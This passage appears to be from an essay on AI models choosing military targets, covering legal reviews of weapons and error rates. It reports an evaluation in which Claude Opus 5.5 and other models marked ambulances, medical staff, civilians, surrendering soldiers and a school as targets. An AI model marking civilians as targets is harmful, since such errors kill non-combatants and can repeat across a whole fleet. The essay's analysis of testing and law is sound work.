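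Vals AI, an American firm that tests AI models, asked models to mark military targets in computer-generated drone images. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. In real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, Opus 5.5 marked a school beside a military compound as a target in 69 percent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the results unacceptable.

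These were general-purpose models answering a simple request, not built into a targeting system, so the percentages aren't failure rates for a weapon. The existing way of choosing targets didn't protect that school either, and American missiles reportedly hit it on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren.

The 69 percent does show how persistent a model's mistake can be, and a vote among copies wouldn't correct one this common. Human crews share training and can share mistakes too, but they are less alike than copies of one model, which can repeat an error across a whole fleet. Reviewers who have learned to look for signs of tiredness and haste may also miss machine errors more often than human errors.

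An uncrewed aircraft has some advantages over a crewed one. A pilot may fire early because waiting could be fatal, but an uncrewed aircraft can fly closer for another look because its owner can accept losing it. The owner could reasonably hold it to a stricter standard than a crew, at least where holding fire endangers nobody else. At a minimum, the owner should compare attacks on civilians separately from other errors, and compare both the rate per patrol and the expected total per year.

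### What the law requires

The main treaty on these questions is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules. Under the treaty, attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets and do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat the person as one. They must not use a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military target, or launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

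None of these rules sets a failure rate. They use the terms "feasible", "doubt" and "excessive", which must be judged for each attack, based on what the commander knew at the time. A commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake hasn't necessarily broken the law, even if civilians die. But if the commander sends out an agent knowing that it misidentifies one fishing boat in 100, the resulting deaths are much harder to call a mistake, so a measured error rate can matter legally.

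Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. It specifies no test method or acceptable error rate, and each state conducts its own review. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, which sets no maximum failure rate either. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross advises reviewers to consider how accurate and reliable a weapon is, including its failure rate, but gives no maximum for that rate.

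Reviewers would need to know an agent's error rate in the place where it will operate, because false targets can outnumber real ones where real ones are rare, as in the Patriot example. If one boat in 1,000 is a warship, about 91 percent of the boats that a 99 percent accurate agent identifies as warships will be civilian. The same agent might be lawful to use in a naval battle far from shipping lanes and unlawful in a busy strait.

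States have agreed on numerical reliability limits for weapons before. A 1996 protocol on mines requires that no more than 10 percent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Those limits are easier to write than a limit for an agent, because engineers can lay out a few thousand mines, wait four months and count the ones that still work.
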